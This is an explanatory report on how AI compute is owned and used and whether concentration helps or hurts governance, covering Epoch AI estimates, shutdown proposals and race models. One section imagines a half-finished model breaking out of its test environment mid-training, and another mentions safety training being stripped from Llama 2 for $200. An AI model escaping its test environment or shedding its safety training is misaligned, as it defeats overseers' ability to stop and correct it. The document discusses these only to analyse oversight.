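# Concentrated AI Compute: Coordination, Legitimacy and Who Should Be in Control

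## What do concentration, centralised control and coordinated governance mean?

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Five American companies own most of it, and a handful of developers use it to build the most capable models. Some researchers and officials think the technology is easier to keep safe when there are few firms to persuade, inspect or command. Others object that having so few firms leaves decisions affecting everyone to people the public cannot remove or question. Both camps tend to confuse how many firms hold the chips with who gives the orders and whether anybody follows common rules.

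### Chips, clouds and developers

Most current AI models are neural networks, large sets of adjustable numbers called weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to making a model. Data, algorithms and finished models are cheap to copy. Compute comes from physical chips, and whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A data centre with thousands of chips also draws so much power that it is hard to hide.

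Training produces the model. The computer processes vast amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the model's weights as it goes. Developers measure this work in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to notify the US government of any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and to report any cluster of chips in one data centre that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster with exactly that peak speed would need at least 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, a little under twelve days, to reach the notification threshold. In practice it would take longer, because chips rarely run at their peak. A large training run therefore happens in a particular place and lasts long enough that somebody could in principle interrupt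 it.

Inference is the use of a finished model, such as to answer a question typed into a chatbot. A single inference takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but popular services perform so many that inference used most AI compute in 2024, according to an estimate by Sastry and colleagues. The balance varies between companies. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) split its compute in 2025 about evenly between inference and research and development. Much of the research share goes to experiments, and only part of it to the final training run of a new model. Counting a company's chips is therefore a poor way to learn what it uses them for.

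Three kinds of business produce or use AI compute: chip makers, cloud providers and frontier developers. Chip makers design and manufacture the processors, and a small number of firms dominate several steps of that work. Nvidia is the best-known designer, and analysts compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak 8-bit speed. Cloud providers buy the chips, install them in data centres and rent out time on them. The largest data-centre owners are called hyperscalers: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in some counts, Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that together they hold over 70% of the world's AI compute. Frontier developers train the most capable models of their time, often on rented hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, own very little of the hardware they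 use.

The businesses overlap, and rivals regularly rent computing capacity to each other. Google designs its own chips, owns a cloud, trains its own models and rents capacity to Anthropic, a competitor. SpaceX has its own frontier developer, SpaceXAI, and rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google.

### Three conditions that come apart

Concentration means that a few actors own or use a large share of compute, whether or not they act together. Five companies can hold most of the world's AI chips while racing each other, keeping their safety findings secret and having no agreements with one another.

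Centralised control means that one body can decide what compute is used for, even if it owns none. If thousands of firms each owned a few chips, a single ministry with the power to license chips could still bind them all. US export rules are a partial example. In October 2022 the US government prohibited the sale of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations, but that rule governs who may have the chips, not what lawful buyers do with them. In a closer example, US export restrictions made Anthropic halt access to two of its models on 12 June 2026, although the government owned neither the models nor the chips that ran them. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* recounts.

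Coordinated governance means that separate actors follow common rules or agreements about AI. Banking is coordinated in a similar way. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point to the international standards against money laundering, under which financial institutions keep records, verify identities and block illicit payments. Banks remain separately owned competitors, and no central office decides where each customer's money goes.

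The examples of coordination in AI are much weaker than those in banking. On 29 September 2026 six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that the law firm Crowell & Moring summarises in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The signatories promised to monitor their models during training and deployment and to accept audits and third-party evaluations. The accord is voluntary, so the companies share a common rule that nobody can enforce and that each may drop at will.

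Much of the confusion in this debate comes from inferring one of these conditions from another. A few companies can hold the chips even if no one can coordinate them, and a strong central regulator can oversee many companies. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a cloud provider that enforces a state's export controls. With only a change in governance, the same provider and equipment could supply the monitoring and graduated penalties that a shared pool of compute would need.

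### The supposed trade-off

Legitimacy means having the right to make decisions that bind other people. In sociology, it means being believed to have that right. Accountability means having to explain one's decisions to someone who can judge them and impose consequences.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in dividing accountability into three conditions: outsiders can observe the conduct (information), a competent body can demand a justification (debate), and that body can impose consequences (judgment). An arrangement can meet one condition without meeting the others. For example, a regulator that receives a safety report every quarter but has no power to act on it meets only the information condition.

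The argument over concentrated compute centres on two claims. The *coordination claim* is that concentration makes it easier to coordinate on safety and on the use of resources such as chips and electricity. The *legitimacy claim* is that concentration makes decisions about AI less legitimate and less accountable.

The same facts about hardware lend some support to both coordinated governance and centralised control. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is a good place to intervene because outsiders can detect it, measure it and deny it to particular users, and because its supply chain has so few firms. They also list the centralisation of power among the risks of governing AI this way. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* states the risk more bluntly, arguing that when a resource is trivial to meter and deny, its holders will restrict access to it by default.

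Both claims could be true without there being a trade-off. A trade-off exists only if no workable design achieves the better coordination without the loss of legitimacy and accountability. Suppose five companies coordinate well and answer to nobody. If another arrangement would coordinate just as well and also answer to courts and voters, the public would give up nothing by switching to it. If the alternative is a little slower or costs more, a smaller trade-off remains, and the question becomes how much delay or expense accountability is worth.

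There is also reason to doubt that coordination and legitimacy conflict. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) says that central governance could provide stability, but warns that too much centralisation creates single points of failure, and crises of legitimacy when the central authority makes mistakes. If that is right, a body that nobody can question will eventually coordinate badly too, because nobody can correct its mistakes.

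One proposal is for governments to pay for compute and share it out by public rules. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) objects that a public cooperative that hands out access to closed commercial models only moves the gatekeeping to whoever runs the cooperative. The paper limits this objection to careless versions of the idea and accepts that others could work, depending on their allocation rules, licences and purchasing terms.

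### Stopping a dangerous training run

Suppose a developer is a week into a large training run when the half-finished model starts breaking out of its test environment. Someone should stop the run within hours. The arrangement in place heavily affects who can detect the danger, who can stop the run, and who can challenge an order to stop or a refusal to stop.

With five rival companies and no regulator, the developer's own staff learn of the problem first, and perhaps nobody else does. If the developer rents its chips, Heim and colleagues judge that the cloud provider can probably use billing records and basic hardware data to distinguish large-scale training from inference and measure how much compute the developer has used. The provider cannot tell what data the developer is using, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the developer's code and data. It would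 notice an enormous training run but not know that the run was dangerous. Where the developer belongs to the company that owns the data centre, as at Google and Meta, no outside provider has even this partial view.

The developer can stop the run, and so can the provider, by cutting off access. The other four companies cannot stop it, and nothing obliges them to halt similar runs of their own. If the provider cuts off access, the developer could sue over the contract. If the developer continues the run, its employees can protest and journalists can write about it, but no outsider has the authority to overrule the developer.

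The United States in late 2026 was fairly close to this case. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) notes that no comprehensive federal law governed the development or deployment of AI. The government's pre-release model reviews were voluntary and gave it no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Officials could still use other powers, as they did when Anthropic's models were suspended in June.

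If a country put all its frontier training into one national project, the project's managers could inspect everything. One order could end a training run, and no domestic competitor would be left to continue the same work, though foreign developers could. Challenging the managers would be much harder. If the director wrongly refused to stop, a court or parliamentary committee would have to rely on the project itself for the facts, and the project would probably classify many of them.

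Recent American practice suggests how this could go. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) describes a de facto federal licensing system for AI models whose text the administration had not published by mid-October. The libertarian Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* complains that the executive can impose significant sanctions on an AI company without a specific statute or predetermined rules to bind it. Cato is generally suspicious of regulation, but its complaint is fair by Bovens's test, because people cannot hold an official to rules they have not seen. A national project could have better safeguards. Sastry and colleagues discuss several mechanisms, including multiparty control, which would require more than one party to consent to a risky run.

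The remaining arrangement is many developers under one regulator. California published a detailed plan for this in November 2026, recommending new powers over advanced AI. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Detection would no longer depend on the developer alone. Licensed outside organisations would assess models continuously and give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

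These assessors may not be independent enough. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) quotes Rif Saurous of the auditing nonprofit METR telling a state hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. The recommendations therefore suggest that officials consider assigning the auditors themselves.

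Under a California proposal, the developer would be the first party responsible for stopping a training run, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Companies would prepare containment procedures with their cloud providers, including a way to halt training, and the state would step in only when a company could not or would not act. A state order would take effect immediately. The developer could then ask a court for a temporary injunction, and the state's emergency office would have to investigate after every order. The legislature would still have to enact the proposal. According to the plan itself, models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

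Other drafts give the power to shut down AI systems to different bodies. A bipartisan bill in Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. A draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in October 2026 would have the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and would forbid any other federal body to do so. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* gives the threshold as a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates protested that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic said it would revise the text.

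The two plans differ mainly in when a court reviews the order to stop the imagined training run. Under California's plan, the run stops before the review, so the developer loses some days of work if the order was mistaken. Under Anthropic's draft, the run continues until the court rules, so a slow ruling exposes everyone else to any danger from the run. Neither plan changes who owns the chips or how many companies train models. The developer's chance to contest the order, and how soon the order takes effect, would depend on how legislators wrote the statute.

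## Who owns and who uses the world's AI compute?

An order to stop a training run has to reach the company that owns the chips or the company using them, and these are often different companies. Epoch AI publishes estimates of both ownership and use, which it infers from company accounts, analysts' reports and studies of large data centres.

### The owners

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers, counting Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that around three quarters of Google's compute comes from TPUs, the chips it designs for itself, while the other four rely mostly on Nvidia. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute. The remaining quarter or so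 belonged to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, to SpaceX, and to buyers that Epoch AI could not identify.

As of November 2026, the ownership series had not been extended past that point, although the computing power that chip makers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Newer sales figures are mixed on whether ownership is becoming more concentrated. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That would raise Google's share if Google kept them all, but Broadcom also planned to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic. The five hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue had fallen to slightly over 50% by January 2026, because other customers' purchases were growing faster.

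To make these estimates, Epoch AI first works out how many chips of each type the makers have sold, mostly from their revenue and average prices. It then divides the chips among buyers. It assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. For Nvidia's chips, it starts with what Nvidia tells investors about roughly how much of its data-centre revenue comes from the biggest cloud companies, then uses analysts' reports to split that share between them. For 2025 it assigned about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7–8% to Oracle.

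Epoch AI checks the result against each company's capital expenditure (capex), the money spent on buildings and equipment. For instance, analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at 11%. If that had still been true in 2025, Nvidia would have received a shrinking part of Meta's capex even though Meta was spending more on AI, so Epoch AI raised the figure to 13%. Finally, it runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median.

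Small changes in the inputs can change these estimates a lot. When Epoch AI revised its assumptions about Broadcom's profit margins, its estimate of TPU computing power rose by 36%, although the estimated number of chips rose by only 5%. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted about a million H100-equivalents twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other". Removing the duplicates cut the world total by about 5%. This probably explains why an earlier Epoch AI post gave the five companies' share as about two-thirds, since a 5% smaller total raises 67% to roughly 71%.

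The H100-equivalent is an imperfect measure because it counts only peak arithmetic speed. Training depends heavily on that speed, but inference also depends on memory and on how fast data moves between chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates how many long, multi-step tasks the world's chips could run for AI agents. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak 8-bit speed grew only 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the agent capacity but 50% of the peak speed, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). Because Google's chips are mostly not Nvidia's, it may have less than a quarter of the world's capacity for running agents.

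Epoch AI also counts a chip when the seller books the revenue, which can be months before anyone switches it on. When a technology company and outside investors jointly own a data centre, Epoch AI credits it to the technology company. It does not record where the chips are.

### The owners' home countries

According to an Oxford University count reported by GZERO Media, American companies run 87 AI computing hubs, around two-thirds of the world total. Chinese companies run 39 and European companies six.

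By this count China has about 30% of the hubs, around six times its share of compute in Epoch AI's estimates. The main reason is probably that China's hubs are smaller, and the count gives every hub the same weight. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

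Epoch AI's figure for China is probably somewhat low. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and it also excluded smuggled chips until Epoch AI added an estimate of them at the end of April 2026. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports to China. Even so, Epoch AI doubts that smuggling amounts to the millions of chips China would need to come close to the American hyperscalers.

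Neither source shows which government has legal power over a given data centre. American hyperscalers often build abroad, so a country can host a large data centre and still depend on a foreign company to run it.

### The users

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates for the five American developers that it believes have the most compute. The estimates cover research, training and inference in December 2025 and are given in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI considers each range 90% likely to contain the true figure.

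| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's number has good support. The company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data centre power capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how to convert power capacity into a number of chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives a very similar figure, 1.64 million.

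Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's compute relies largely on a figure from a competitor. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three quarters of OpenAI's own. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, and widens its range to allow for error. Epoch AI also has to estimate how much of Google's and Meta's compute goes to their AI labs, and those ranges are so wide that Google DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI.

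The five medians add up to about 6.1 million. Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but not all of them were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. It cautions that the estimates are tentative but concludes that the five developers probably used less than half of the world's compute. The later medians put their share at 38% if installation takes one quarter and 51% if it takes two, so the conclusion is likely but not certain.

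Much of the rest is used for more ordinary work. Google and Meta use AI chips to choose which ads and posts to show people, and Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Smaller developers and companies running open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, also need chips. A rule that applied only to the five developers might therefore miss more than half of the world's AI compute, while a rule for the five hyperscalers would cover most of it, including most of what OpenAI and Anthropic rent.

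### A concentration index for the five developers

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Treating the five developers as the whole market, and using Epoch AI's medians, gives:

28.45² + 25.84² + 19.42² + 16.26² + 10.04² ≈ 2,220

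Five firms of equal size would score 5 × 20² = 2,000. The result of 2,220 is only a little higher, so the five are fairly close in size and none dominates the group. But the index would be the same whether they used 1% of the world's compute or 99% of it. If their shares were calculated from the 16 million H100-equivalents that may have been running worldwide, the five would contribute only about 325 points to a worldwide index. Calculating the full index would also require the shares of every other user, which Epoch AI has not estimated.

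### Tenants and landlords

OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025, and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. They rent because few young companies could afford to build their own data centres. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. At that price, the 1.4 gigawatts that Anthropic reportedly used at the end of 2025 would have cost about $53 billion, compared with the company's revenue of $4.5 billion that year.

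Some companies that rent out compute also invest in the AI developers that use it. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, points out that Microsoft first traded compute for a share of OpenAI's profits, and that Amazon has repeatedly bought Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The stakes do not give the investors control. Siegler, a commentator who thinks the arrangement gets too little attention, sees them as hedges in case the investors' own AI projects fall behind.

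Cloud companies also compete with the AI developers that rent their chips. Google DeepMind cannot use the chips that Google rents to Anthropic. The big cloud companies also sell access to Claude to their own customers, and Anthropic reportedly paid them $360 million in 2025 as their share of that revenue. A developer may have no operational control over the chips that serve these customers, so it may be unable to switch those chips to its own research.

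In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an older SpaceX data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes Anthropic as the biggest customer of SpaceX's AI business, which makes a competing model.

Companies that own chips also depend on their largest customers. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic plausibly used more than half of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, so Amazon would be reluctant to lose it. But the customer is probably in the weaker position while chips are scarce. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand even at record spending, and Epoch AI notes that the hourly price of renting chips rose by about 30% in early 2026. Amazon could probably find new customers for its chips long before Anthropic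 could find a million chips elsewhere.

### Why compute concentrates

Building AI compute costs more than most companies and many countries can afford. The five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the June quarter of 2026, up 87% from a year earlier (Chen, 2026, *Chart*). The Center for European Policy Analysis estimates that independence in cloud computing and AI could cost Europe close to $600 billion over ten years, GZERO Media reports. Axios reports a forecast that the hyperscalers will spend nearly $700 billion on AI capex in 2026 alone, more than Europe's estimated ten-year cost.

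Large buyers are also better placed to get scarce chips. Epoch AI found that memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors together, limited chip production in 2025. When a factory cannot fill every order, a customer who can commit billions of dollars years ahead has an advantage over one who wants a few hundred chips. By August 2024, Google had reportedly ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, worth about $15 billion. Anthropic's contract with Google for up to one million TPUs shows that a company that rents compute can also reserve chips on this scale, but only through an owner that has them.

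Power is scarce for similar reasons. The record power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and developers want large sites because they help train more capable models. Between November 2023 and January 2025, Oracle leased more than two gigawatts of American data centres, more than any other company, and companies that came later had to look elsewhere.

Custom chips add to the advantage of large companies. Designing a chip costs about the same whether a company makes a thousand or a million, so it is worthwhile only for companies that will use a very large number. Once they have a design, they can add compute more cheaply and depend less on Nvidia. Google spent about $12–13 billion on TPUs, its custom chips, in 2025.

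### What could change by 2028

The leading developers' share of compute could grow quickly. In what it calls a naïve illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Their share would then grow by a third each year, reaching about 47% by the end of 2028 if they had 20% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts their actual starting share at 15–20%, and starting from 15% would give about 36%.

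Spending since then fits the direction of this scenario. In November 2026, Josh You estimated in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending was growing about threefold a year. Google and Meta could raise the five developers' share further by giving their AI labs more of the chips they already own.

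The growth could also slow. OpenAI internally forecasts capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold. As the two companies take up more of the world's chip supply, they can grow only about as fast as that supply does. Epoch AI estimates that quadrupling every year would then require world AI capital spending to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

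The hyperscalers that rent out compute may also run short of cash. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that their capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Amazon's October results showed negative free cash flow of $42.4 billion, meaning it spent that much more than its business brought in. Customers could also switch to open-weight models, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts about four months behind the best closed ones. More of the world's compute would then run other developers' models.

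Ownership could spread even as use becomes more concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered investing in their own compute, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. If they buy enough, the hyperscalers' 71% share will fall, and the leading developers will have more chips that no cloud provider can switch off.

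## Why might fewer holders of compute make AI easier to govern?

There are two main arguments for having few holders of compute. The first is that chips are easier to find and withhold than anything else that goes into an AI model, so a government that wants to influence AI has good reason to start with them. The second is that a small group of companies may have less reason to cut corners than a large one, and less trouble keeping an agreement. The first argument is well supported, but it has less to do with ownership than it first appears. The second comes from simple mathematical models and depends heavily on their assumptions.

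### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI when they published in 2024, name four properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled staff.

Compute is *detectable*. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. But an owner could hide a site underground, and satellite images of a data centre do not show whether its machines are running AI.

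Unlike ideas, compute is *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it by unplugging it. The US government had no such option in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute is *quantifiable* because inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one runs, while nobody has a comparable measure of a research team's talent.

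Finally, compute has a *concentrated supply chain*. In 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML built.

Only the last of these properties is about concentration, and it concerns the companies that make chips, not those that own them. Inspectors could count chips, and owners could unplug them, just as well if ten thousand companies each owned a few hundred. Sastry and colleagues argue that the narrow supply chain strengthens the other properties, since a regulator can ask one manufacturer where the chips went. Concentrated ownership helps in a more limited way. Most developers rent their chips, so a few cloud companies can report on many users.

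### What governments could do with them

The paper derives three uses of compute: visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who is building advanced AI. Cloud companies could verify the identity of large customers and report big training runs. Chip makers and resellers could record every transfer of an AI chip in an international registry, which auditors would check for missing chips. Chips might also keep encrypted logs of their work, so a developer could prove to an inspector how much compute a model had used without handing over its data.

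Allocation means influencing which AI systems get built, when and by whom. A government could subsidise compute for medical research or cyberdefence, or for poorer countries. It could also try to control how fast the whole field advances. One proposal is a compute reserve, which would buy most of the leading chips and release them gradually. The reserve might fill only half of each order, hold back the rest for six months, and then review whether safety work had caught up.

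Enforcement means preventing or punishing violations. Manufacturers could limit how fast a chip communicates with chips outside an approved group, so that nobody could link thousands of them into a training cluster. Chips could also require a digital licence that a regulator renews, and slow down or stop when it expires. Sastry and colleagues call such built-in controls highly speculative. More simply, cloud companies could demand audit results before supplying large amounts of compute. Sastry and colleagues suggest that regulators set those conditions, because cloud companies make money by granting access.

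Many of these tools work best when a few firms or officials can apply them, but that concentration also makes them dangerous. Sastry and colleagues admit that a compute reserve may give excessive power to its member states or the individuals who run it, and that companies may capture the regulator and use it against competitors. They warn that control over compute carries the same risks as other centralised government power, which has often entrenched inequality, suppressed dissent and led to poor economic decisions. They recommend leaving consumer hardware alone, limiting compute controls to harms too large to remedy afterwards, reviewing the rules at least once a year, and letting people challenge decisions in court. They disagree among themselves about which of the tools, if any, would be desirable.

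Some dangers would also escape any control over large clusters. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. No rule written for giant training runs would cover a similarly small model that helped design pathogens. Researchers used one chip and $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights were public. Better algorithms also steadily reduce the compute needed for any given ability. Control over compute therefore works best on the most capable general models, for as long as those need the most chips.

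### A race between teams

Sastry and colleagues note that spreading compute to many countries could make international coordination harder. In support, they cite *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

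The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race, and when it is small, a team can win by skimping on safety.

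The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own. The simplest case is that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. Suppose every team has chosen the same s, and one of them lowers it by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cost is an extra risk of disaster, ε, but the team bears that cost only if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. The gain equals the cost when se/µ = 1/n. Therefore:

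s = µ/(en), and the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, every team chooses total safety and the risk is zero. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team becomes less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own shortcuts. A shortcut still helps the team as much as before.

With µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 1 − 1/2 = 50% for two teams and 1 − 1/5 = 80% for five.

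Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for better-informed teams. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 1 − µn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] when µ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] otherwise. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of s = ∆/e, up to a maximum of 1, where ∆ is its lead over the runner-up. If the leader were any safer, the runner-up would gain by cutting precautions to overtake it. The risk is then 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] when µ is below e. When µ is larger, (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] is added to this.

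These formulas give the following risks of disaster at e = 1.

| Whose capability each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 10, two teams | µ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams add little risk when skill dominates, unless the teams know each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can even make the race slightly safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against a large field. Extra teams also add little risk when skill counts for almost nothing. If µ is 0.1 and nobody knows any capabilities, the risk is already 95% with two teams and rises only to 98% with five.

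Adding a team raises the risk more when there are few teams already. With µ = 1 and no information, going from two teams to three raises the risk from 50% to 67%, but going from five to six raises it only from 80% to 83%. A merger that reduced five teams to four would lower the risk from 80% to 75%. Most of the benefit comes from the last few mergers, which is one reason some people propose merging developers into a single project.

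Nobody can measure µ or e for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that every team draws its capability from the same range, but a company with far more compute than its rivals probably starts ahead. If all teams know each other's capabilities and e = 1, a leader runs a 20% risk of disaster when it is 0.8 ahead and a 90% risk when it is 0.1 ahead. By this reasoning, one dominant developer would be safer than a few evenly matched ones. The five leading American developers have fairly similar amounts of compute.

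Foreign rivals also count as teams. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a contest between the United States and China could become a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation, although it says China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Merging companies at home would not remove this rivalry and might intensify it. With µ = 1 and no information, five companies with an enmity of 0.4 run a 50% risk, the same as two hostile powers with an enmity of 1.

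Some of the same philosophers dispute that racing is rational. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain that supporters of a race see it as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A side that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0, so each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing makes catastrophe more likely for the winner too, and that winning may not bring the dominance supporters expect. They concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but argue that each side can influence what the other does. If they are right, the main obstacle to cooperation is mistrust, and having fewer rivals still helps because there are fewer to reassure.

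### One reckless actor among many

A large group can be dangerous even if its members aren't competing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers actors who all want what is best for everyone but decide separately whether to do something that is hard to undo, such as publishing dangerous research. Some will overestimate the benefits, and the larger the group, the more likely it is that someone will be optimistic enough to go ahead.

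If n actors decide independently and each has a probability p of taking the reckless step, the probability that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 5%, this is 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14% for three actors and 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% for ten.

The benefit of having fewer actors depends on how independent their mistakes are. If all ten actors trained at the same universities, read the same papers and trusted the same flawed safety test, they might all make the same mistake or none of them might. If their decisions matched perfectly, the probability of at least one actor making the mistake would be 5% for any number of actors, so reducing the number wouldn't help. Suppose instead that there is a 2% chance of an error that everyone shares, and the rest of each actor's 5% risk is independent. The probability is then about 11% for three actors and 28% for ten, so concentration still helps, but less than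 it would if all the risk were independent.

The calculation also assumes that the remaining actors are no more reckless than those they replace. Three actors would be just as dangerous as the original ten if each had a 16% chance of taking the step instead of 5%. This could happen if the companies that survived consolidation were those that had taken the most risks, or if nobody was left who could criticise them with authority.

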